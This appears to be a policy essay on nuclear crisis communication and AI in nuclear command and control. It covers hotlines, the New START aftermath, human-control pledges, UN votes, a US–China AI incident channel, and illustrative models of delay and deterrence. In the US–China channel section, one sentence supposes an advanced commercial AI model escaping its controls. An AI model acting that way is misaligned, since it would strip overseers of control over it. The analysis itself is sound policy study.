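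The accidents agreement of 1971 requires each government to contact the other immediately after an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each must also do so if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with that system, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. This second duty could cover some false alarms produced by AI, but the precedent is poor. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Governments have obvious reasons not to tell an enemy that their satellites have just produced a false alarm.

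The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to stop US and Soviet warships and aircraft from harassing each other at close range. Commanders may not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships or simulate attacks on them, and they must signal dangerous manoeuvres. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut many other contacts. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and the agreement did not limit how many ships either could have.

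Nuclear risk reduction centres opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988 to handle more routine messages. Their staff exchange notices in fixed formats at any hour. Under an agreement from the same year, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile and says where it will take off and land. In 2013 the two governments agreed to also use the centres for serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration did so in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The two governments could add AI incidents in the same way.

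### What survived the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that no successor has been agreed. The two countries had halted on-site inspections under the treaty in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. They stopped exchanging data under it after Russia suspended participation in 2023. The four older arrangements did not expire with New START because they did not depend on it, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

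An agreement can remain in force while nobody uses it. On 20 November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the special line between the Russian and American presidents was not in use. The next day Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new missile able to carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Both governments said that Russia had given brief notice through the risk reduction centres, about 30 minutes by the Kremlin's account. The 1988 agreement did not require this notice because the missile's range was too short.

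China is outside most of these arrangements, though it has had a leaders' line with the United States since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. It has agreed to notify Russia, but not the United States, of missile launches, although it did notify Washington before a test over the Pacific in September 2024. American warning staff therefore can't treat a lack of notice before a Chinese launch as unusual.

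### How a channel fails

Nuclear rivals sometimes fail to use the channels they have. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, although the two armies have a hotline. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of missile tests covered only ballistic missiles.

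In other cases, the other side doesn't answer. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats struggled to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials may refuse calls as a protest, or because they don't know what they are allowed to say until their leaders have met, and better equipment would not solve either problem.

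The person who answers may also lack authority. China's defence minister deals mainly with other countries' militaries, while the Central Military Commission commands the forces, so a call between defence ministers may reach someone who cannot order a ship to turn round. Messages can also reach a government without getting to the people who need them. Norway notified Russia of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews.

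Finally, the receiver may doubt a genuine message or believe a fake one. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. India said the minister had made no such call. Voice-cloning software has since made such tricks much easier. Encrypted text on a dedicated line is harder to fake because a forger would need the codes. But the codes show only where a message came from, not whether the sender is telling the truth.

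### One network for all the nuclear powers

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed CATALINK, a crisis line that would be harder to disable and its messages harder to forge. Most existing hotlines connect only two countries and rely on a few cables, satellites and ground stations, which an attacker could disable. CATALINK would connect the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states, giving each a simple device for sending, receiving and authenticating short encrypted texts. The network would send each message by several routes, including satellite and radio. The designs would be open to inspection, because no government would trust a rival's device that it could not examine.

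If each route had a 30 per cent chance of still working in a war, the chance that at least one of four independent routes worked would be about 76 per cent. The gain would be smaller if a single cyberattack or power failure could disable several routes.

A network like CATALINK could also reach countries that an ordinary hotline leaves out. If the United States and China were close to war, Russian radars might detect what their forces were doing, and Moscow could receive the same explanation that Beijing did. But CATALINK couldn't force a leader to answer or to tell the truth. It remains a proposal, and governments would have to agree on who may hold the devices and send messages in a leader's name.

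### What governments have promised about human control

Communication channels help rivals after something has gone wrong. Promises to keep humans in control are meant to prevent one kind of mistake, and they differ in how much of the nuclear system they cover.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. This covers more than the launch decision, since "informing" the president could include warning and advice. But the promise does not keep AI out of warning or advice, because an officer who passes on an AI system's assessment is also in the loop. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes France and the United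 Kingdom describing their own policy in similar words.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's statement of 16 November 2024 is narrower. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording would still allow software to identify a launch, judge it to be an attack, recommend a response and draft the order, as long as a person made the decision. The statement would not have prevented any of the five false alarms described earlier, because all five arose in the warning system.

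| State | Public position | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The 2022 review and the 2024 statement with China | The launch decision, and a human in the loop for critical actions that inform it or carry it out |
| France and the UK | National policy in similar words | Much the same as the American review |
| China | The 2024 statement with the United States | The launch decision only |
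| India | A statement at the UN in October 2026 | The launch decision only |
| Russia | No comparable promise | Nothing specific |
| Pakistan | A warning about military AI without human control | Military AI in general |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Nothing specific |
| North Korea | A 2022 law providing for automatic retaliation | If an attack endangers its command system, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" |

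North Korea's law does not necessarily refer to a machine. Its leaders may have told officers in advance to fire if they lose contact, which would leave the decision with people but take it away from anyone who could still negotiate. Russia's experts stressed human oversight in confidential talks with experts from the other four recognised nuclear powers. That is a weaker assurance than a public promise from the Kremlin would be, particularly from a country that built Perimeter.

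According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari set out India's position to a UN committee on 19 October, saying that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but his principle applies only to the final decision.

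### The argument at the United Nations

The General Assembly has asked for more than any nuclear-armed state has promised. In the non-binding resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they put this into practice, and to confirm that their systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

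The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). No nuclear-armed state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). A committee had approved the text in November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it in committee, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* also lists France, Israel and North Korea as voting against it there.

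France opposed the resolution even though it takes note of France's own promise of human control. A government that wants people to decide on a launch can still object to the rest of the text, which covers warning and communications, asks for published doctrine, and calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. American officials objected more generally to a companion resolution on military AI, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

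The resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for its session in autumn 2026, but positions had changed little. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States considered the UN the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence. On 4 December, a UN conference of countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Their absence matters because only they can change how their own systems work, although other countries can keep the subject on the agenda.

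### Why a promise of human control is hard to check

American and Russian inspectors counted missiles under New START, but inspectors would find it much harder to establish who or what makes a decision inside a command post. The same computers could wait for an officer's approval or act without it, and a software update could switch them from one to the other the day after an inspection. To prove that an officer's approval was necessary, a state might have to reveal code and procedures that would help a rival attack the system. Inspectors would also need to know whether the officer could see contrary evidence, reject the computer's advice and take time to decide, as the earlier test of human control requires.

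Governments that promise to control NC3 may also mean different things by the term. In China, it refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The American definition, described earlier, is broader, so the two governments could agree to the same wording on NC3 and take on different duties.

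Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states start by identifying the features of AI systems they consider destabilising, rather than starting with the broader idea of human control. The states would then work out what human oversight should mean for each nuclear function, and support this with safety standards, reliability tests and ways to oversee compliance. A first list of features might include software that can send an alert to national leaders without approval, or a single program that processes data from every sensor. In return, a country with few submarines might ask for limits on AI that tracks submarines.

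States could act on parts of such a list without opening their command posts. They could describe how they test warning software, say how many people must review an alert, or invite observers to an exercise in which staff reject a false alert. Observers would learn only that the staff can reject a machine's advice, since the real system might work differently. A state that names what it fears also shows its rival where to apply pressure.

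Su and colleagues also want early goals that states can easily reach, so that the talks continue. They suggest using existing forums, such as the summits on responsible military AI (REAIM). The next summit is in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik. Private talks may be better for two rivals to discuss the weaknesses of their warning systems.

### Rules for incidents involving autonomous systems

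In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum for rivals to share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. He thinks it could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents and might reduce the risk that an accident with such a system leads to escalation.

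The 1972 agreement suggests what the rules might look like. An uncrewed vessel could have to display a signal showing that nobody was aboard, and keep a set distance from the other side's warships. Its owner could have to report within an hour if it lost control of the vessel. Both sides could bring tracking records to a yearly meeting and go through the close encounters. (These are illustrations of the idea, not terms that Horowitz has proposed.)

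Rules about conduct would be easier to check than a promise about who is in control, because B can measure how close A's drone came but cannot see how it makes decisions. Each government would also have to answer for what its machines did, whether or not a person had ordered it, so that a navy could not send drones to harass a rival's ships and then blame the software.

Such rules would work best for surface ships and aircraft that both sides can track, and the agreement would probably begin there because collisions harm both navies. The rules would do little about underwater drones that secretly follow submarines, and a state that wants to track a rival's missile submarines is unlikely to accept a minimum distance.

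Horowitz also mentions a possible agreement on human involvement in early warning, which Biden and Xi's agreement did not cover. He thinks even the United States and China might want one because neither gains from an inadvertent war. Another starting point is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a set of voluntary norms that 60 countries have endorsed. China and Russia were not among its early supporters, so they would need a separate process.

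### The US–China channel

The newest channel came out of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also reported a channel for AI incidents.

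In a speech in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI dialogue between the US and China had begun but that they were still setting up the direct channel. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani agency Report, cites the official text of the speech and says each side would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own superintelligence models.

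That wording seems to fit an advanced commercial model escaping its controls better than it fits a fault in missile-warning software, which may use a small, specialised program. Unless the two governments define an incident to include faults in military systems, officers may not know whether to use the channel for them.

The governments may also learn of an incident too late. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. In China the government has broad powers over technology companies, but several agencies share supervision of AI. Lee and Hedlin therefore think both countries need better reporting at home before the channel can be of much use. For a military system, the armed forces would already have the information, and the harder question would be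 whether they were willing to disclose it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under that version, a president could approve a campaign and leave software to choose thousands of targets.

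The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to decide which incidents the channel should cover.

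On 19 November Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin. The three leaders declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which prints the declaration's text, notes that it does not mention AI. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals. The promised dialogue could still be useful, because Russia is not part of the US–China channel and has not made the promise that Biden and Xi made.

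### One message about a malfunction

Suppose that during a week of tension over Taiwan, American software assigns patrol routes to underwater drones in the South China Sea. It misreads an instruction and sends 12 drones towards waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol. Chinese sonar picks up several of them. China's leaders may think that the United States is about to attack their second-strike capability, and the United States wants to tell them about the mistake.

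The table gives invented times for each step, first if the two countries have to improvise and then if they have prepared. In the prepared case, a duty commander may send the message without asking the White House, both sides have agreed on a translated form, and the Chinese officer who receives it has a list of people to call.

| Step | Improvised | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| The American operator notices the error and orders the drones back | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
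| Someone with authority agrees to tell China | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Staff write and translate the message | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A Chinese duty officer receives and acknowledges it | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| The message reaches both the sonar analysts and the leadership | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Analysts compare it with what the drones are doing | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

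Settling in advance who may speak and whom the receiver must tell accounts for most of the time saved, while the equipment saves only nine minutes.

The message should give the number of drones, their last known positions and the time of the error. It should say that nobody has ordered an attack and what China can expect to see next, for example that all the drones will surface and turn east within 30 minutes. It should also name someone who can answer questions and say when the next message will come.

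China can check some of this. The codes should show that the message came through the official channel, and an officer can confirm it over the defence telephone link. Analysts can compare the reported positions with their sonar, watch whether the drones surface, and look for other signs of an attack, such as American bombers or submarines moving into position. They can't confirm that software caused the error, but in the first hour the cause matters less than what the drones do next. The United States could share the software's records later, but it could edit them first, and the full records might reveal how its drones search for submarines.

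Some invented figures show how much more China could learn from the drones' visible behaviour than from the message. Suppose Chinese analysts initially put the chance that the drones are part of an attack at 10 per cent. They think the United States would send this message in 90 per cent of malfunctions, but also in half of attacks, as a cover. The message alone would lower their estimate only to about 6 per cent. If they also expect the drones to surface on time in 90 per cent of malfunctions but only 5 per cent of attacks, seeing this happen would lower the estimate further, to about 0.3 per cent.

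If the drones fail to surface, the estimate rises to about 37 per cent, far above where it began. The American commander should therefore promise only what the drones can reliably do. If three have stopped responding, the commander should report which three and where they were last heard from. Admitting this is embarrassing and reveals a weakness, but it does less harm than a promise that China sees broken.

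Even the prepared version takes about an hour, twice the flight time of a missile from Russia to the United States. It suits a crisis that develops over hours, such as one about drones or missile launchers leaving their bases. If a Chinese warning system falsely reported incoming missiles, China could ask Washington whether it had launched any, but an attacker would also deny it. A channel is more useful if it gives notice before a launch. A US–China version of the 1988 agreement would let warning staff check a missile on their screens against an expected test, though it could not help them with a false alarm caused by software.

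## Weighing what crisis management costs deterrence

The pauses, checks and communication channels proposed in the argument's fifth claim could also weaken deterrence. A rival could attack during a pause or lie over a hotline, and it may be more willing to start a crisis if it expects the crisis to end safely.

How much each of these dangers matters depends on the crisis. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort nuclear crises into four types by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. The last column of the table applies these types to crisis management.

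| Type of crisis | Incentive to go first | Leaders' control over escalation | Main cost of crisis management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Strong | Good | Delay may cost a state its weapons |
| Firestorm | Strong | Poor | Delay may cost a state its weapons, and a safer crisis may invite challenges |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Poor | A safer crisis may invite challenges |
| Stability-instability | Weak | Good | Little of either |

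The choice is hardest in a firestorm, where crisis management costs the most but leaders also have the greatest need of it.

### When delay invites an attack

Delay endangers a state if an enemy could use the time to destroy its weapons or cut its leaders off from them. Suppose state B would gain 50 by destroying all of state A's nuclear weapons but would lose 1,000 if any survived and A fired them. (These figures, like the others in this section, are invented.) Attacking makes sense for B only if its chance of destroying them all is above about 95 per cent.

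If A always waits for an attack to land, and B's chance of success is then 97 per cent, B can expect to gain 18.5 by attacking. If B instead thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that A would fire on warning, B's chance of success falls to about 87 per cent, and it can expect to lose about 83. If A promised to wait, it would give up the only thing that deterred B.

But A could also deter B by hiding a few more launchers. If that cut B's chance of success to 90 per cent, B could expect to lose 55 by attacking, even if it knew that A would wait. A would no longer need to risk launching on a false alarm. A state in A's position should therefore make its forces more survivable before it gives up the option to launch on warning. It can immediately adopt procedures that involve no loss of weapons, such as checking each sensor's data separately.

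The United States and Russia can give priority to slower procedures, provided that their leaders could still send orders after an attack. Britain has far fewer weapons, but it keeps all of them on submarines and always has at least one submarine at sea, so it can also wait as long as nobody finds that submarine. The objection to delay is most serious for Pakistan and North Korea, which Horowitz expects will regard their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable.

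Other states could join them. Cimbala and Lowther argue that Cold War arsenals had so many spare weapons that fairly simple warning and command systems were good enough. Leaders with smaller forces may fear losing everything and be more inclined to pre-empt. A state may also discover its weakness only when a crisis begins. Hermann points out in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* that important units may then be under maintenance or busy elsewhere. Planners should therefore count the weapons that are ready on an ordinary day.

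Survivable forces give leaders more time to decide but take years to build, and a rival can sometimes provide that time sooner by removing a threat. Hermann cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. When the United States agreed to remove them, Soviet leaders no longer had to fear such a sudden attack, and they did not have to change their own procedures. The treaty ended in 2019, but a strong state could still give a weaker rival more time by keeping its fastest weapons at a distance.

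Cimbala and Lowther quote the analyst Martin Libicki, who says there is time for crisis management to work when there is little pressure to respond quickly, a temporary loss is tolerable, and there are grounds for giving the other side some benefit of the doubt. Survivable forces help with the first two conditions but not with the third, which depends partly on whether the other side has been honest.

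### Talks as cover for a military build-up

The Cuban missile crisis became the model for crisis management, but it began with a Soviet deception carried out partly through private talks. On 4 September 1962 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy that there would be no offensive missiles in Cuba. Moscow had not told Dobrynin the truth. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer whom the Kennedys used as an unofficial link to Khrushchev, brought a similar message in early October, after missiles had arrived. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Kennedy that Soviet military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy had seen photographs of the missile sites two days earlier but did not mention them to Gromyko.

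The blockade then gave Soviet crews time to keep working. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, American analysts thought most of the medium-range sites were ready to fire. Kennedy had accepted this risk, but to limit it he kept reconnaissance aircraft over the sites and the blockade in place while he negotiated. In his letter of 27 October, he made stopping work on the bases the first condition of a settlement.

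A rival can also use talks to hide an attack. Japan's fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor on 26 November 1941, and its diplomats kept meeting American officials in Washington until the day of the attack.

These cases suggest four safeguards:

- Offer a pause in return for something visible, such as a halt to construction or ships staying in port.
- Make the pause shorter than the time the rival would need to gain a decisive advantage. If loading an invasion force takes 48 hours, leaders might agree to pauses of 12 hours and renew each one only after checking the ports.
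- Keep watching, and tell the rival at the start that surveillance will continue, so that it does not mistake the flights for preparations to attack.
- Exempt the forces that make waiting safe. Submarines already at sea should stay there.

Cimbala and Lowther describe how cyber operations bring two aims into conflict. Each side wants to get inside the other's networks to foresee or obstruct a nuclear strike, but each also needs the other to receive and believe its messages. Commanders should therefore leave the rival's crisis channels alone, even if they could learn something by breaking into them.

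AI could make a pause easier or harder to check. Software can search satellite images for new construction more often than analysts can. But Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may do more to improve military deception, acting as a "fog of war machine". Geist thinks this could help nuclear deterrence hold, since forces an enemy can't find are safer. Better deception would also make it harder to confirm that a rival had stopped moving its launchers. A pause should therefore cover things that are hard to hide, such as large ships and airfields.

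### Safer crises, but perhaps more of them

As Schelling described, some deterrence works through the shared risk of an unintended war. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books on nuclear competition, finds that their arguments still support the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation discourages war between states that can destroy each other. Governments that make such escalation less likely may weaken this deterrent.

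Suppose a challenger would gain 5 by seizing some territory and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If p is the chance that its challenge leads to war, the challenge is worthwhile when

5 > 1,000 × p,

which means when p is below 0.5 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance of war, the challenger would risk an expected loss of 10 for a gain of 5, and should hold back. If better procedures cut the chance to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2 and the challenge becomes worthwhile. The procedures have removed the restraint.

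That doesn't mean they have made nuclear war more likely. Some crises happen even at the higher risk, because a challenger wants something worth more than 5, misjudges the danger or gets into a crisis by accident. The table starts with two such crises a decade.

| Crises per decade | Chance of war in each | Approximate chance of war per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
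| 10 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 4% |

The total risk falls unless crises become more than five times as frequent. Whether such an increase is likely depends on how frequent crises were before. Hermann lists seven superpower confrontations from the first decades of the Cold War, several of which recurred. With a fivefold increase, seven in 25 years would become seven every five years, which is hard to imagine. But if fear of escalation had limited two rivals to one crisis in 50 years, a fivefold increase would mean only one a decade. If it had prevented every crisis, any new one would add to the danger.

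A government could cut the chance of war per crisis to only 0.6 per cent, which would still deter this challenger. Two crises a decade would then carry a total risk of 1.2 per cent. Cutting the chance to 0.2 per cent would be safer unless it made crises more than three times as frequent. Nobody can adjust the risk of an accidental nuclear war that precisely, and challengers differ in how much they want.

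The calculation also leaves out every other way to deter a challenge. Lonergan lists several, including denial (making the attack likely to fail), entanglement (ties that mean an attack would also harm the attacker) and norms against certain acts. Denial could replace the restraint that safer procedures remove. If troops already on the territory cut the challenger's chance of success to 30 per cent, its expected gain falls from 5 to 1.5. The challenge is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 0.15 per cent, so a chance of 0.2 per cent is enough to deter it.

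A challenger also responds to the risk it perceives, which may differ from the real risk. Separate sensor displays and a named dissenter reduce the chance of a mistaken launch, but a rival may never know about them. If Johnson is right that leaders tend to overrate their control over events, many challengers already underestimate the risk, and making a crisis safer would remove less restraint than the model assumes. Some risk would also remain. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, trace it to leaders' self-control and their control of others as well as to accidents, and a better warning system would not stop a leader from losing his temper.

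Shared risk also restrains defenders. Early in the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin put Russian nuclear forces on what he called a "special combat duty regime". *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites Janice Stein's argument that he exploited uncertainty about nuclear use, and that the Biden administration responded by signalling more clearly which advanced weapons it would not supply. The risk helped Russia, the aggressor, to limit outside support for Ukraine. Reducing that risk might sometimes discourage aggression, because the victim could expect more help.

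Threats can also cause the crises they are supposed to prevent. In *We All Lost the Cold War*, Stein and Richard Ned Lebow reconstruct what leaders were thinking in two crises. According to a Publishers Weekly summary, they conclude that American threats did more to provoke than to restrain the Soviet Union in 1962, and were irrelevant during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. If they are right about 1962, a less threatening policy could mean fewer crises.

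Other factors missing from the calculation weaken the case for crisis management. Johnson suggests that leaders may find it easier to back down from a danger that nobody controls, because doing so looks less like losing a test of wills. In a safer crisis, they would lose that excuse. The calculation also covers only nuclear war. If challenges became three times as frequent, the risk of nuclear war would still fall, but there might be more conventional fighting and more lost territory. This is an example of what scholars call the stability–instability paradox, in which states that feel safe from nuclear war may fight more at lower levels. A government that adopts safer nuclear procedures should therefore strengthen its defences in the places a rival is most likely to test.

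### Lebow's charge that crisis management is an illusion

Lebow had attacked crisis management itself some years earlier. Lebow (1988), in *Nuclear Crisis Management*, which he subtitled *A Dangerous Illusion*, identifies three causes of the First World War and argues that each could also start a nuclear one:

- Pre-emption, when a state attacks because it believes the enemy is about to.
- Loss of control, when military plans and orders take leaders further than they chose to go.
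- Miscalculated escalation, when leaders take a step that they wrongly expect the other side to tolerate.

These causes are largely built into the forces and plans before a crisis begins, so it is an illusion that a calm president with good advisers can deal with them then. For example, Cimbala and Lowther think that the officers of an American submarine under attack during the Cold War might have launched their missiles if they had lost contact with Washington and had no orders to the contrary. However skilfully the president was negotiating with Moscow, he could not have told that crew not to launch.

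Lebow also doubts that leaders would stay calm. He documents past crises in which stress made leaders erratic or even paralysed them, and expects a nuclear crisis to be worse because they would have less time and far more to lose. The title of his final chapter, "Toward Crisis Stability", fits his diagnosis. If forces and plans cause the danger, governments need to change them before a crisis.

Hermann, writing at about the same time, was less pessimistic about crises. He compares leaders to the operators of a dam after days of heavy rain. If they do nothing, the dam may fail, but if they know they can open the floodgates, the crisis need not make the dam less safe. He also thinks a crisis can improve decisions for a while, because governments put their best people on the problem and the most senior officials can overcome bureaucratic obstacles. But he expects fatigue to set in as the crisis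 goes on. His comparison supports Lebow's point about preparation, since the operators can only open floodgates that somebody has already built.

Another reply is that the comparison with 1914 has limits, because many leaders then expected to win a war and have a country left afterwards. A nuclear state that can't disarm its enemy can't expect that, so pre-emption should tempt it much less. This reply does not address war through loss of control or miscalculation, which can happen without anyone wanting it.

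The best answer to Lebow is to accept most of his criticism and widen what counts as crisis management. Removing launch on warning, listing the standing orders that take effect in an alert and giving notice of missile tests all address, in peacetime, the causes he identifies. Lebow (2018) later proposed reassurance and diplomacy as alternatives to strategies based on threats, in *Avoiding War, Making Peace*. A government can use both long before a crisis, although it would still need to threaten retaliation against an enemy that nothing could reassure.

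AI strengthens the charge. It could help a state find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that the attacker might expect the victim to hesitate before replying with nuclear weapons, which makes pre-emption more tempting. If the threatened state adopts launch on warning or delegates authority to fire, its leaders lose some control. Miscalculation becomes more likely where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, which is the case that worries Ford.

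AI could also encourage the overconfidence that Lebow warned about. Officials might run thousands of simulated crises between language models and believe they had learned how to manage a real one. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that such simulations should not be treated as wargames, because a wargame is a way to study how people think under strategic conditions. Researchers can learn about the models from these simulations, but little about what a frightened president would do.

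AI can also help in a crisis, for example by sorting warnings faster and better protecting command networks, but governments would have to build and test such tools in advance. AI therefore strengthens Lebow's case against emergency crisis management but does not rule out crisis management that governments prepare in peacetime.

### Putting deterrence inside crisis management

A government that treats crisis management as an emergency add-on chooses its weapons, plans and threats for how well they deter or how useful they would be in a war. When a crisis starts, it turns to hotlines and pauses, but its earlier choices have left little time to use them. If it instead treats deterrence as part of crisis management, it asks before adopting each weapon, plan or threat whether leaders on both sides could still stop, explain themselves and back down in a crisis.

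Suppose a government can buy software that tracks a rival's mobile missiles. In a war, the government could use it to destroy some of them before launch and cut its own losses from 1,000 to 800. But the rival may become more afraid of losing its forces and put them on higher alert. If this raises the chance of war per crisis from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, the government's expected loss per crisis rises from 2 to 2.4, leaving it less safe. The software would be worth having only if the chance of war stayed below 0.25 per cent. A government that thinks of crisis management as an add-on might buy the software without weighing this risk, and only then propose a hotline.

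The same test applies to threats. Lonergan warns that if nobody can call off an automated or very fast punishment once it has begun, the target may doubt that complying will keep it safe. To pass, a threat must state what the target must not do, leave it a way out and come from a leader who can still order the forces to stop. The automated launch system that Lowther and McGiffin want would do badly on this test, because in automatic mode it could respond before anyone had explained a mistake.

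A government would still have to deter a rival that wanted a war, so it would keep its threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack, along with the hidden forces and command links that make the threat believable. It would give up some of its ability to win a nuclear war and some of the leverage it gets from frightening rivals. Officials responsible for war plans may not accept that loss, so someone outside their chain of command needs the authority to delay a purchase or a plan.

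Rivals may not notice restraint that exists only in software. A government that decides not to track another state's launchers gains little if that state assumes they are being tracked anyway. The government would do better to hold back things that others can see, such as the drones and fast missiles it would need to destroy the launchers after finding them.
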